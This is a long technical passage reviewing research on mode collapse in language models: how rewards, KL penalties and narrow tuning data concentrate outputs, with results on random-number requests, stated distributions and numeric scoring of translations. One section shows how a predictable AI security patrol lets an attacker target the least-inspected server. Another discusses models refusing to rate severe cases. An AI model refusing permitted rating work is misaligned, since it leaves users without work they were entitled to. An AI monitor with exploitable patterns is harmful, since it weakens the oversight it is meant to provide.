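A reward model learns from raters' pairwise choices, so what it learns depends on the raters. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use the standard assumption that each rater has an implicit preference distribution p over answers and prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). They show that, with enough comparisons, the reward then equals the logarithm of p plus a constant.

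One experiment used simulated raters whose preference distribution had two separate peaks of different widths. After 32,768 comparisons, a small neural network had recovered both peaks. Learning a reward from comparisons does not in itself remove the less popular peak.

Their result also shows that a weaker preference can narrow a distribution by the same amount when β is lower. With β = 1, reducing the SD from 10 to 4.5 in the constructed example requires a rater distribution with an SD of 5. Such raters choose 50 over 55 in 62% of comparisons, and 50 over 60 in 88%. With β = 0.1, the same reduction requires raters to choose 50 in only 51% and 55% of those comparisons. At a low β, a preference too weak to notice in a sample of ratings could therefore more than halve the spread.

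The assumption about choice is less plausible when raters disagree with one another. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may have trouble learning from a group with diverse viewpoints. Numeric answers pose a further problem because raters mostly judge whole replies. They may prefer a reply that gives "7" because its explanation is clearer, and training then makes that number more probable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

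### Typicality bias

If raters tend to prefer familiar text, they could narrow a distribution without preferring any particular number. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and regard it as a basic cause of mode collapse. They draw on psychological findings that people like and believe text more when it is easy to process. They propose a prompting method, verbalized sampling, as a remedy.

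They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, and write the reward as

reward(y) = true quality(y) + α log reference(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the KL solution gives

tuned(y) ∝ reference(y)^γ × exp(true quality(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is above 1. Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's distribution is the reference distribution raised to the power γ, which is equivalent to sampling complete answers at a temperature of 1/γ. For a normal distribution, this keeps the mean the same and divides the SD by the square root of γ. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, γ is 4, so an SD of 10 becomes 5.

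To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, and both were highly statistically significant. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

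This is good evidence that the more typical answers won more often, but weaker evidence that they won because they were typical. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may also be more probable under a base model. In a second test in *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This test has the same problem, and it did not hold correctness constant. One of the datasets contains judgments by GPT-4 instead of people.

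The estimates of α do not show how much narrowing to expect either, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 fitted to the per-token average becomes about 0.003 in the formula. That gives a γ of 1.03 with β = 0.1, which would hardly change the spread, and 3.85 with β = 0.001. A bare number is only a token or two long, so α would shrink little or not at all. But HelpSteer's raters judged written answers, and nobody has shown that people prefer typical numbers to the same degree.

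When all answers are equally good, typicality bias raises the reference model's distribution to a power. This cannot change which answer is most probable, so the tuned model should have the same most probable answer as the reference model. In Ansari's tests of random integers, where no number is better than another, the most probable answer moved from 30 to 15 in one Gemma model. Typicality bias alone cannot explain that shift, but it may have sharpened the distribution after some other change, such as instruction tuning, had moved the peak.

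### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues locate the problem in the KL penalty. For two answers, the solution can be written as a product of proportions. With β = 1,

tuned share of A ∝ reference share of A × raters' share of A

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B by 51% to 49%, and the reward model represents that split perfectly. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the tuned model gives A 51%, which matches the raters. But if the reference model gives A 90%, the tuned model also gives A about 90%, so the raters' near-even split has hardly any effect. When the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, the tuned model does the same. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

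Reducing β weakens the influence of the reference model but exaggerates the majority's preference. If the reference model is evenly divided and the raters again split 51% to 49%, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. It reproduces the raters' proportions only when β = 1 and the reference model is evenly divided.

To test whether reference models strongly favor one answer over another in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated each answer's share of the pair's combined probability. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were more even. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two long answers can easily differ by a huge factor. This reasoning applies more to a score at the end of a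 long explanation than to a short numeric answer, since "6" and "7" may have similar probabilities on their own.

One proposed replacement for the KL penalty adds a term that favours high entropy across plausible answers. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Measured entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so a model can match preferences better and still produce less varied text. However, the entropies are hard to compare because the two sets of answers differed in average length (254 tokens against 108).

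In silicon sampling, the model is meant to predict how a population would answer a question, whereas raters judge which of an assistant's replies they prefer. Matching the raters may therefore be the wrong goal for a numeric prediction. If 51% of raters prefer the reply "agree" to "disagree", it doesn't follow that 51% of the population agrees.

### Do KL-regularised objectives favour collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL-regularized objective itself often specifies a concentrated distribution, so even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. In their example, two answers are equally likely in the reference model, but their rewards differ by 0.1. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as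 likely as the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), on models that score steps of reasoning, makes the opposite claim. It includes a proof that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", because the optimal model gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. Both results follow from the same formula. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets this condition but will never appear in a sample in practice. The proof therefore does little to show that predictions stay spread out, which depends on how much probability remains away from the peak.

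The direction of the KL divergence makes less difference than the textbook labels suggest. The usual version is called "mode seeking" and the reversed version, KL(reference ‖ tuned), is called "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues show that under the reversed penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability divided by the difference between a constant and its reward. In their two-answer example, this leaves the worse answer with about 0.5% of the probability, far more than the 10⁻⁴³ under the usual penalty, but the better answer still has 99.5%.

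If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A model that favoured one correct answer over another by 15 to 1 will still do so after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But training has preserved an existing imbalance between the two answers rather than narrowed the choice between them.

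Training can even make the choice between answers more balanced. In one of the paper's simulations, the reference model favoured an answer with a reward of 0.75 over one with a reward of 1.0 by about 6.7 to 1. The tuned model kept that preference when β was above 0.132, gave both answers equal probability at 0.132, and favoured the better-rewarded answer below 0.132. A small change in β can therefore change which answer is most likely as well as the spread, so a tuned model can end up with a different favourite number from its base model. According to the abstract of the conference version, the target depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty.

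### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes instead of its end point. In their idealised model, the learning signal for an answer is its current probability p multiplied by its advantage a, meaning its reward minus the average reward. For two answers i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

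If two answers are equally good and better than average, training raises the probability of the more likely one by more, which widens its lead and makes its next increase larger.

In a constructed example, two correct answers start with probabilities of 50% and 30% and have a reward of 1, while a wrong answer starts at 20% and has a reward of 0. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the equation puts the correct answers at 78% and 21%. The first is then 3.7 times as likely as the second, up from 1.7 times, although both have the same reward.

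Under Sinha and colleagues' own equation, collapse depends on the rewards, although they call it inevitable. If all the possible answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the imbalance between the two correct answers grows only because there is also a wrong answer, and it grows more slowly as the wrong answer becomes less likely. With a KL penalty, the solution restores the original odds of 50 to 30, since the two rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse, which is fair when β is very small and the pull back towards the reference is weak.

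Researchers tested the idea on a grid with several equally good destinations. A model trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, went to the same destination on nearly all its attempts, even with a bonus for high entropy. When they divided each reward by how often the model had reached that destination, the distribution came about nine times closer to the target on a two-dimensional grid, but about 30% closer on a four-dimensional one. The experiment supports the mechanism but provides little evidence of how much it contributes to narrow ratings or forecasts from a language model.

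### Narrowing without any reward

Instruction tuning uses no reward, but it can still narrow the output distribution when each training prompt has only one answer. Suppose a model should answer heads or tails with equal probability, and each training prompt appears once, with the result of one coin flip as its answer. A model that memorises this data always gives the same answer to a given prompt, when it should give each answer half the time. It has no overall bias towards heads or tails, because the two are equally common across prompts.

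The analysis in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this precise. It uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are identical. For a fair coin this is 0.5, and for the memorising model it is 1. On average over repeated training runs with fresh data,

model's collision probability = target's + variance + squared bias + 2 × (target · bias)

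The variance measures how much the fitted probabilities change from one run to the next. The bias is the average fitted distribution minus the target, and the last term measures how much that bias overlaps with the answers the target already favours. In the coin example the bias is zero, so the variance accounts for the entire increase of 0.5.

More answers per prompt reduce the problem quickly. If all scores on an eleven-point scale are equally likely, the collision probability should be 0.09. On that scale, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data has an expected collision probability of 1 with one answer per prompt, 0.18 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred.

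Real models generalise across similar prompts. If thousands of similar essays in the training data have different grades, a model can learn that such essays get a range of grades, even though each essay appears only once. A large and varied dataset encourages this, while long training on few examples encourages memorisation. The overlap term can also be negative, in which case the model's outputs may be too varied. The researchers found deviations in both directions when they trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, using 100 sample sizes and 100 runs at each.

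More data does not widen the output distribution if the examples are too uniform. Developers often train on answers that a careful writer would consider best, or on model outputs that received top ratings, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. Averaging can also remove variety from numeric data before training starts. If a dataset gives each essay the average of four teachers' grades, it omits their disagreement. A model can fit that dataset perfectly and still produce grades for an essay that vary less than a group of teachers' grades would.

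### Rewarding a number for being accurate

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can reward a prediction for being close to the true value. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error. For a given case, let m be the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. If the model draws its prediction at random, the expected reward is

−(outcome variance given the inputs) − (model's mean − m)² − (variance of the model's draws)

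The model cannot affect the first term. The second is best when the model's average prediction is m. The third subtracts the variance between repeated draws from the reward, so the optimal model predicts m every time.

The within-prompt spread is then zero, but the across-case spread is exactly right for a predictor. In the earlier example, where the outcome SD is 10 and the correlation is 0.6, the predictions have an SD of 6. A study of repeated draws would report total collapse in this model, even though it has the lowest possible squared error.

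Adding a KL penalty can compress the predictions across cases. Suppose the earlier reference model, with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, gives the same distribution for every case because it has not learned to tell them apart. The reward now peaks at each case's own m, with βs² = 25 as before. The penalty pulls the predictions towards the reference mean, so the tuned mean is 50 + 0.8 × (m − 50). The predictions' averages therefore have an SD of 4.8 instead of 6, and the calibration slope is 1.25. If the reference model's averages had already been correct for each case, the penalty would not have moved them.

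Other accuracy rewards favor different predictions. Penalizing absolute error favors the median. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise favors the most common value, which can hide differences between cases, as greedy decoding can.

A reward can also apply to a whole predicted distribution. If the reward is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), training favours stating the correct spread, even if the model gives the same distribution on every run.

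### Does safety tuning teach cautious middle answers?

Safety tuning teaches an assistant to avoid alarming claims, present several sides of a disputed question and hedge when uncertain. If the assistant carries those habits over to numbers, it may rate most symptoms as moderate, choose the neutral option in a survey and give probabilities near 50%.

Suppose the reference model's average answers for two patients are 40 and 60, each with an SD of 10 across repeated draws, and suppose safety tuning rewards answers near 50 for everyone, with βs² = 25. Under the KL solution, the tuned averages are 48 and 52. The model still ranks the patients correctly on average, but the difference between them has shrunk from 20 to 4. If the original averages were well calibrated, the calibration slope is now 5. Rewarding answers near the middle would therefore reduce both the spread of repeated answers to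 one prompt and the spread of average answers across cases, without lowering the correlation between those averages and the truth.

Training a model to write cautiously may also make its numeric predictions more moderate, but this is still a conjecture. Much harmlessness training works on written replies. In Srivastava and Aggarwal's description of Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to a set of written principles. A principle against harmful advice doesn't imply any particular point on a numeric scale. Caution could even favour an extreme, since a cautious doctor who is unsure about a risk may rate it as high.

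Some survey results also suggest a lean towards one end of the scale. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attempts to estimate which survey options a model favours before it sees any particular question. It reports that the model gave disproportionate probability to some options, especially "very important", and generally favoured positive answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), simulated American voters leaned towards the socially desirable answer more than real respondents did, though the pattern differed between models. A general pull towards the midpoint is therefore a poor description of the errors in these surveys. Neither study isolated safety tuning, so caution could still affect answers to other questions.

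The hypothesis is easy to confuse with ordinary regression to the mean, because the average answer on many scales is near the middle. A better test would use a scale whose average is far from its midpoint, such as a symptom questionnaire from 0 to 80 on which most people score below 20. A model that has learned the typical score but lacks information about individuals should give low numbers to nearly everyone, while a model biased toward the middle of the scale should give numbers closer to 40. Researchers could also compare sensitive and harmless subjects with similar statistical properties, such as the severity of depression and the severity of rust on a bicycle. If the hypothesis is correct, safety tuning should compress the predictions about depression more than those about rust.

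The most direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same number of steps, one on safety data and the other on ordinary requests of similar length and style. Comparing the two copies' correlations and calibration slopes on the same cases would show whether the safety data compressed the predictions or made them less informative. Researchers could also vary the amount of safety data to see whether the effect grows with it. Removing refusal from a finished model would be easier, but it may leave other cautious behavior in place.

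A test of whether training narrows a model's ratings has to count refusals separately. If a model declines to rate the most severe cases and researchers drop them, its ratings cover a narrower range and look compressed, even though none of the remaining numbers has changed. If researchers instead record the refusals as a neutral score, the model appears to favor the middle of the scale. Researchers can avoid both errors by comparing the models only on cases that all of them rated, and by reporting how severe the refused cases were.

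## Repeated draws from base and tuned models

In theory, rewards, KL penalties and narrow training data can all concentrate a model's distribution. Researchers can test whether post-training does so in practice by sending the same prompt many times to a base model and its tuned version, then comparing the spread of their answers. Requests for random numbers suit this test because every integer in the range should be equally likely, so it is an error if any number appears more often than chance would explain. Essay grades are less suitable because nobody knows how much repeated grades for one essay should vary.

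### Requests for a random number

Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o several requests, each 200 times, at a temperature of 1. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls and gave only 15 different integers, while uniform sampling would produce about 87. For an integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips and chose G in 47% of requests for a letter of the alphabet. Its decimal numbers between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, with an SD of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

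Other assistants range from complete collapse to a milder bias. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 1 in 33%. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different integers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total. Its distribution is still uneven, but it shows that post-training does not have to reduce a model's answers to a single number. OpenAI has not released GPT-5.4's base model, so outsiders cannot tell which part of its training produced the wider spread.

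Ansari compared the base and tuned versions of 15 open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The total variation distance between a model's answers and an even distribution over the integers from 1 to 30 rose least from base to tuned in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. It rose most in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum possible value of 0.967. The tuned Gemma model answers 17 practically every time. The distance rose from 0.107 to 0.623 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.063 to 0.520 in OLMo-2-7B.

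*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. When asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base model gave no digit a first-token probability above 14%. The reasoning model built on it, with its reasoning switched off, gave 3 a probability of 69%.

On the longer ranges, tuned models are more alike in the numbers they rarely give than in the numbers they give most often. In Ansari's tests, the typical base model gave 1 and 30 about a third as often as the integers between them, and the typical tuned model almost never gave either. On the range from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random draws would, while tuned models almost never gave them. Perhaps tuned models avoid round numbers here because round numbers don't look random. The same models might well favour them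 when estimating a price. These tests show how concentrated a tuned model's answers can become, but not which scores it would give most often in a rating.

West and Potts (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1 in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked the base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four differently tuned versions of each, for an integer from 0 to 10 until each model had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models slightly favoured 7. The tuned versions favoured it much more strongly, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution on a chi-squared measure. Every 70B model, including the base model, was further from even than its 8B counterpart.

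Raising the temperature did not eliminate the difference either. West and Potts raised each tuned 8B model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Its valid answers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the added probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

Counting frequencies alone can make a tuned model look more random than it is. In one of their tests, a single call asked for ten random integers, and the counts from three tuned 70B models were closer to even than those from the 70B base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 against 29. The tuned models' counts were more even because they seldom repeated a number, and ten different numbers out of a possible eleven always give nearly even counts. A truly random sequence of that length typically contains about three repeats, as the base model's sequences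 did.

### Distributions stated in the prompt

GPT-4o's answers did not have the right spread even when the prompt stated the exact probabilities. Jang and colleagues tested seven targets, again with 200 calls each.

| Target stated in the prompt | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 5 every time |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | The first in 98% of calls |
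| 1 or 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | The first every time |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | One number in 94% of calls |

The model followed the parts of the instructions that a single answer can satisfy. When the prompt allowed only 1 and 5, it never gave 2, 3 or 4, but also never gave 5.

The model's logits show why a higher temperature would not fix this. For the 70–30 target, the logit for A was 14.75 higher than the logit for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely at a temperature of 1. A temperature of T changes those odds to e^(14.75/T), so reaching the target odds of 7 to 3 requires

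T = 14.75 / ln(7/3) ≈ 17.4

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1. Of the four uneven targets that Jang and colleagues examined, the three-way target had the smallest gap, 3.75, and even that would require a temperature of about 7.3. Temperature also applies to the whole vocabulary, so at such settings the model would probably produce other words instead of valid answers.

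Asking GPT-4o for a random draw made it more certain of its answer. Adding the percentages to the prompt widened the gap between A and B from 6.50 to 14.75. For the uneven five-way target, the gap went from zero to more than 16. The model apparently used the percentages to identify the best single answer.

GPT-5.4 roughly followed some target distributions, so Jang and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models cannot sample from distributions is too strong for this model. It gave its most common answer in 77% of calls on the 70–30 target and in 65% on the even split between 1 and 5. It did much worse on the three-way target, where it chose one option in 94.5% of calls when the correct share was at most 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on five of the six targets that called for variation.

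Gu and colleagues show how this failure could matter in practice. They told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, the least inspected server got 3.4% of the inspections from one model and 0.1% from each of the other two. An attacker who noticed the pattern could target that server and succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% if the patrol chose evenly.

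They also ran statistical tests on samples from Qwen and Gemini models, and every model failed for both uniform and normal distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed the test for every distribution when each number came from a separate call. A failed test shows that a bias exists but not how large it is, because with a thousand draws even a small bias can cause a failure. Measuring the distance from the target distribution is more informative about collapse.

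### The same targets for base and tuned models

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five stated targets. The mean total variation distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 (which apparently had no RLHF), and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The three pairs were in the same order in a second run with a different random seed.

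The table compares the Llama and Mistral results with the distances that two simple strategies would produce without sampling error. One strategy is to spread answers evenly over all the options, and the other is to always give the most probable option.

| Target | Even spread | One answer | Llama base | Llama tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
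| Fair coin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The tuned Qwen model matched the one-answer strategy to two decimal places on every target, so its collapse was essentially complete. The tuned Llama and Mistral models kept some variation.

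The base models also sample poorly. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30, and on average they did about as well as a model that ignores the percentages and spreads its answers evenly. Part of their advantage therefore comes from spreading out their answers, which this set of targets rewards, rather than from following the instructions. On the 70–30 target, however, the Mistral and Qwen base models came within 0.03 and 0.08, much closer than an even split would, so the percentages did influence their answers.

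Tuning improved one result. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70–30 target, about as close as a perfect sampler would get in 200 draws, while its base model was 0.15 away. Swapping the two percentages would help show whether the tuned model was following the instruction or happened to favour the first option by the right amount.

Mistral's tuned model made a different error on the fourth target, where most of its answers were in the wrong place, whatever their spread. Its distance of 0.73 is worse than if it had given one of the two most probable options every time. A distance that large requires at least 73% of the answers to be among the three middle options, which together should have had 20%.

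The base models' prompts also included three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models' prompts included none. This difference could affect how widely the answers vary.

### Which part of training causes the narrowing

On the same five targets, OLMo-2's mean distance rose at each training stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 in the final one. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so the figures don't show what effect any stage would have alone. Reinforcement learning added the least, but it came last, when the model was already within 0.13 of the 0.54 expected from a model that always gives the most probable answer.

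Jang and colleagues tested whether any additional training would have the same effect by using Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of further tokens that were not instructions. The Coder model's mean distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned assistant. More training alone is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The assistant differs from the Coder model in its chat format, example answers and preference tuning, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

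Jang and colleagues also scaled the effect of tuning up and down. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version, multiplied the difference by a factor, and added the result to the base model. A factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes further in the same direction. The table shows the mean distance from the five targets.

| Fraction of the update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
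|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, instruction tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grew gradually in both models, apart from a negligible initial dip in OLMo-2. The average probability of the most likely answer also rose from the first version in the table to the last, from 0.40 to 0.55 for OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5. Every version received the same prompt with worked examples, so the change in parameters must be responsible. The experiment does not show which training examples or objectives produced that change.

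The tuned Qwen model had a mean distance of 0.459 with the worked examples and 0.540 in its chat format, so the prompt format accounted for roughly a quarter of the original gap between base and tuned models. For OLMo-2 after instruction tuning, the two formats gave almost the same mean distance, 0.317 and 0.321.

Preference tuning seems to matter more in the Llama-3.1 models that West and Potts tested. Three of their tuned versions come from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that applies instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with one version taken after each stage. The models played rock, paper, scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and countered the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even in the long run. Per 100 rounds, the 8B base model had 22 more losses than wins, compared with 25 for the instruction-tuned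 version, 35 for the DPO version and 40 for the final version. For the 70B models, the net losses were 15, 21, 34 and 34, in the same order.

Most of the deterioration in this game thus appeared after instruction tuning. In OLMo-2, by contrast, instruction tuning and DPO contributed about equally to the error on stated distributions. The two studies used different models, training data and tasks, so neither result gives a general ranking of the stages. Neither study isolated the effect of safety tuning.

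### Studies of text diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of text across three versions of OLMo 3's post-training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason step by step, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4%. In the general assistant, instruction tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. Reinforcement learning changed diversity by no more than 5% in either version, and models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

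Karouzos and colleagues link the different patterns to the training data, because the reasoning and assistant versions went through the same sequence of methods. The reasoning model learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the assistant's examples came from more sources. But the assistant's instruction tuning started from the tuned reasoning model, so the two versions are not independent tests. Some of the lost variety was undesirable, since on one set of programming problems only 38% of the fall in diversity remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

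Variation in text is only indirect evidence of variation in numeric predictions. Some replies might all give a score of 7 but explain it in different ways, while others might differ only in the score, with a 4 in one and a 9 in another. A measure of meaning would probably rate the first group as more diverse, even though only the second group's scores vary.

An average over tokens can also hide variation in the score. In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. This is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in tuned ones. But suppose a tuned model always replies with the same ten-token sentence except for the score, which is equally likely to take any of five values. Its branching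 factor is the tenth root of 5, or about 1.17, although the score has not collapsed.

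## Scores given to texts and patients

Unlike a random number, a score can be right or wrong. When a model grades a thousand translations, the variation that matters is mostly between the scores of different translations. Favouring one number does harm if it hides differences that the model could otherwise have reported.

### Translations, corrections and difficult words

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Ayako Sato and colleagues tested whether tuning makes models give certain scores disproportionately often. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The base versions are a proper control, although the developers don't disclose everything they did between the two versions.

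The models did three scoring tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 9. They rated 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs. They rated corrections of grammatical errors in one English and two Japanese datasets, each with more than 3,000 sentences. They rated the difficulty of 445 to 600 words in context in each of nine languages. For every item, the researchers drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, discarded any that were not numbers, moved numbers outside the scale to its nearest end, and averaged the results.

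The tuned models' scores for translations and grammar clustered around 8, and their distributions looked similar even where the human scores were distributed quite differently. The midpoint of the scale is 4.5, so a cautious preference for middle answers does not explain the clustering. The base models' distributions varied more between models and languages.

Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment, their word for instruction and preference tuning, increases this "numerical bias". They measure it by kurtosis. Some of their values are negative, so they must be using excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. The table shows how often kurtosis rose from the base model to the tuned one, and how often the correlation with human scores did.

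| Model | Kurtosis: translation (of 7) | Kurtosis: grammar (of 3) | Kurtosis: words (of 9) | Correlation: translation (of 7) | Correlation: grammar (of 3) | Correlation: words (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Mistral | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 15 of 28 | 12 of 12 | 30 of 36 | 24 of 28 | 8 of 12 | 33 of 36 |

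Kurtosis rose in all the grammar comparisons and most of the word comparisons, but in only just over half of the translation comparisons. The translation results varied greatly by model, with kurtosis rising in every language pair for Gemma but in only one for Qwen. For English to German it rose in all four models, most of all in Gemma, from 0.27 to 128.17. (The paper gives two values for the tuned Qwen model on this pair, 21.05 and 4.21. The first matches Llama's and may be a copying error, but both are well above the base model's 0.53.) For Romanian to English, kurtosis fell from 0.56 to −1.45 in Llama.

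An excess kurtosis of 128 indicates a very tight cluster of scores, but the exact figure depends on a handful of texts. If a model gave one score to 993 of 1,000 translations and a second score to the remaining seven, excess kurtosis would be 138. If eight translations got the second score, it would be 120.

The fall in excess kurtosis to −1.45 doesn't prove that Llama's clusters disappeared either. An even spread over the scale has an excess kurtosis of about −1.2, and lower values usually mean that the scores form two groups. Sato and colleagues list Romanian among the languages in which tuned models' scores concentrate on particular values. Llama may have sorted the translations into good and bad and given most of each group the same score. If so, the sorting was useful, because the correlation between Llama's scores and the human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

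Tuning improved the correlation with human scores in 65 of the 76 comparisons. All four declines in translation came from Gemma, in the four language pairs where its tuned version had the highest kurtosis. The worst was German, where Gemma's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08, so the tuned model's scores barely distinguished better translations from worse ones. In the other three language pairs, where Gemma's kurtosis stayed below 3, its correlation rose. These results are the study's clearest evidence that clustering can reduce accuracy.

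Llama's results on grammar are similar but less dramatic. Its correlation fell in all three datasets, from 0.32 to 0.18 in the English one. Mistral's kurtosis rose even more on the same datasets, but its correlations improved from about zero to between 0.25 and 0.32. The same training can therefore improve a model's performance on the task and concentrate its predictions on one number.

For both translation and grammar, the paper reports a correlation of −0.60 across models and datasets between kurtosis and agreement with human scores. It suggests that users without human scores could choose a judge by the kurtosis of its scores. That advice seems risky, because the −0.60 mixes differences between models with differences between languages. Even the four base models all correlated less with human scores on German than on Romanian. The human scores for German also had the highest kurtosis of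 the seven language pairs. If most of the German translations were of similar quality, scores would bunch together and correlations would be low for any judge.

The same doubt applies to the paper's explanation of why clustering was stronger for German and Chinese than for Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that tuning data contains less Nepali and Sinhala. But translation quality also differs between languages, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

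To test whether some texts receive the most common score in the dataset more often than others, the researchers counted how many of the ten draws for each text matched it. Three of the four tuned models gave that score more often when the German translation and its source were more predictable to a language model, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.31 between the count and a measure of how surprising the text is. Gemma showed no such link. But the most common score was high, and predictable text is often fluent. A good judge would also give more high scores to fluent translations.

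### What averaging ten draws does

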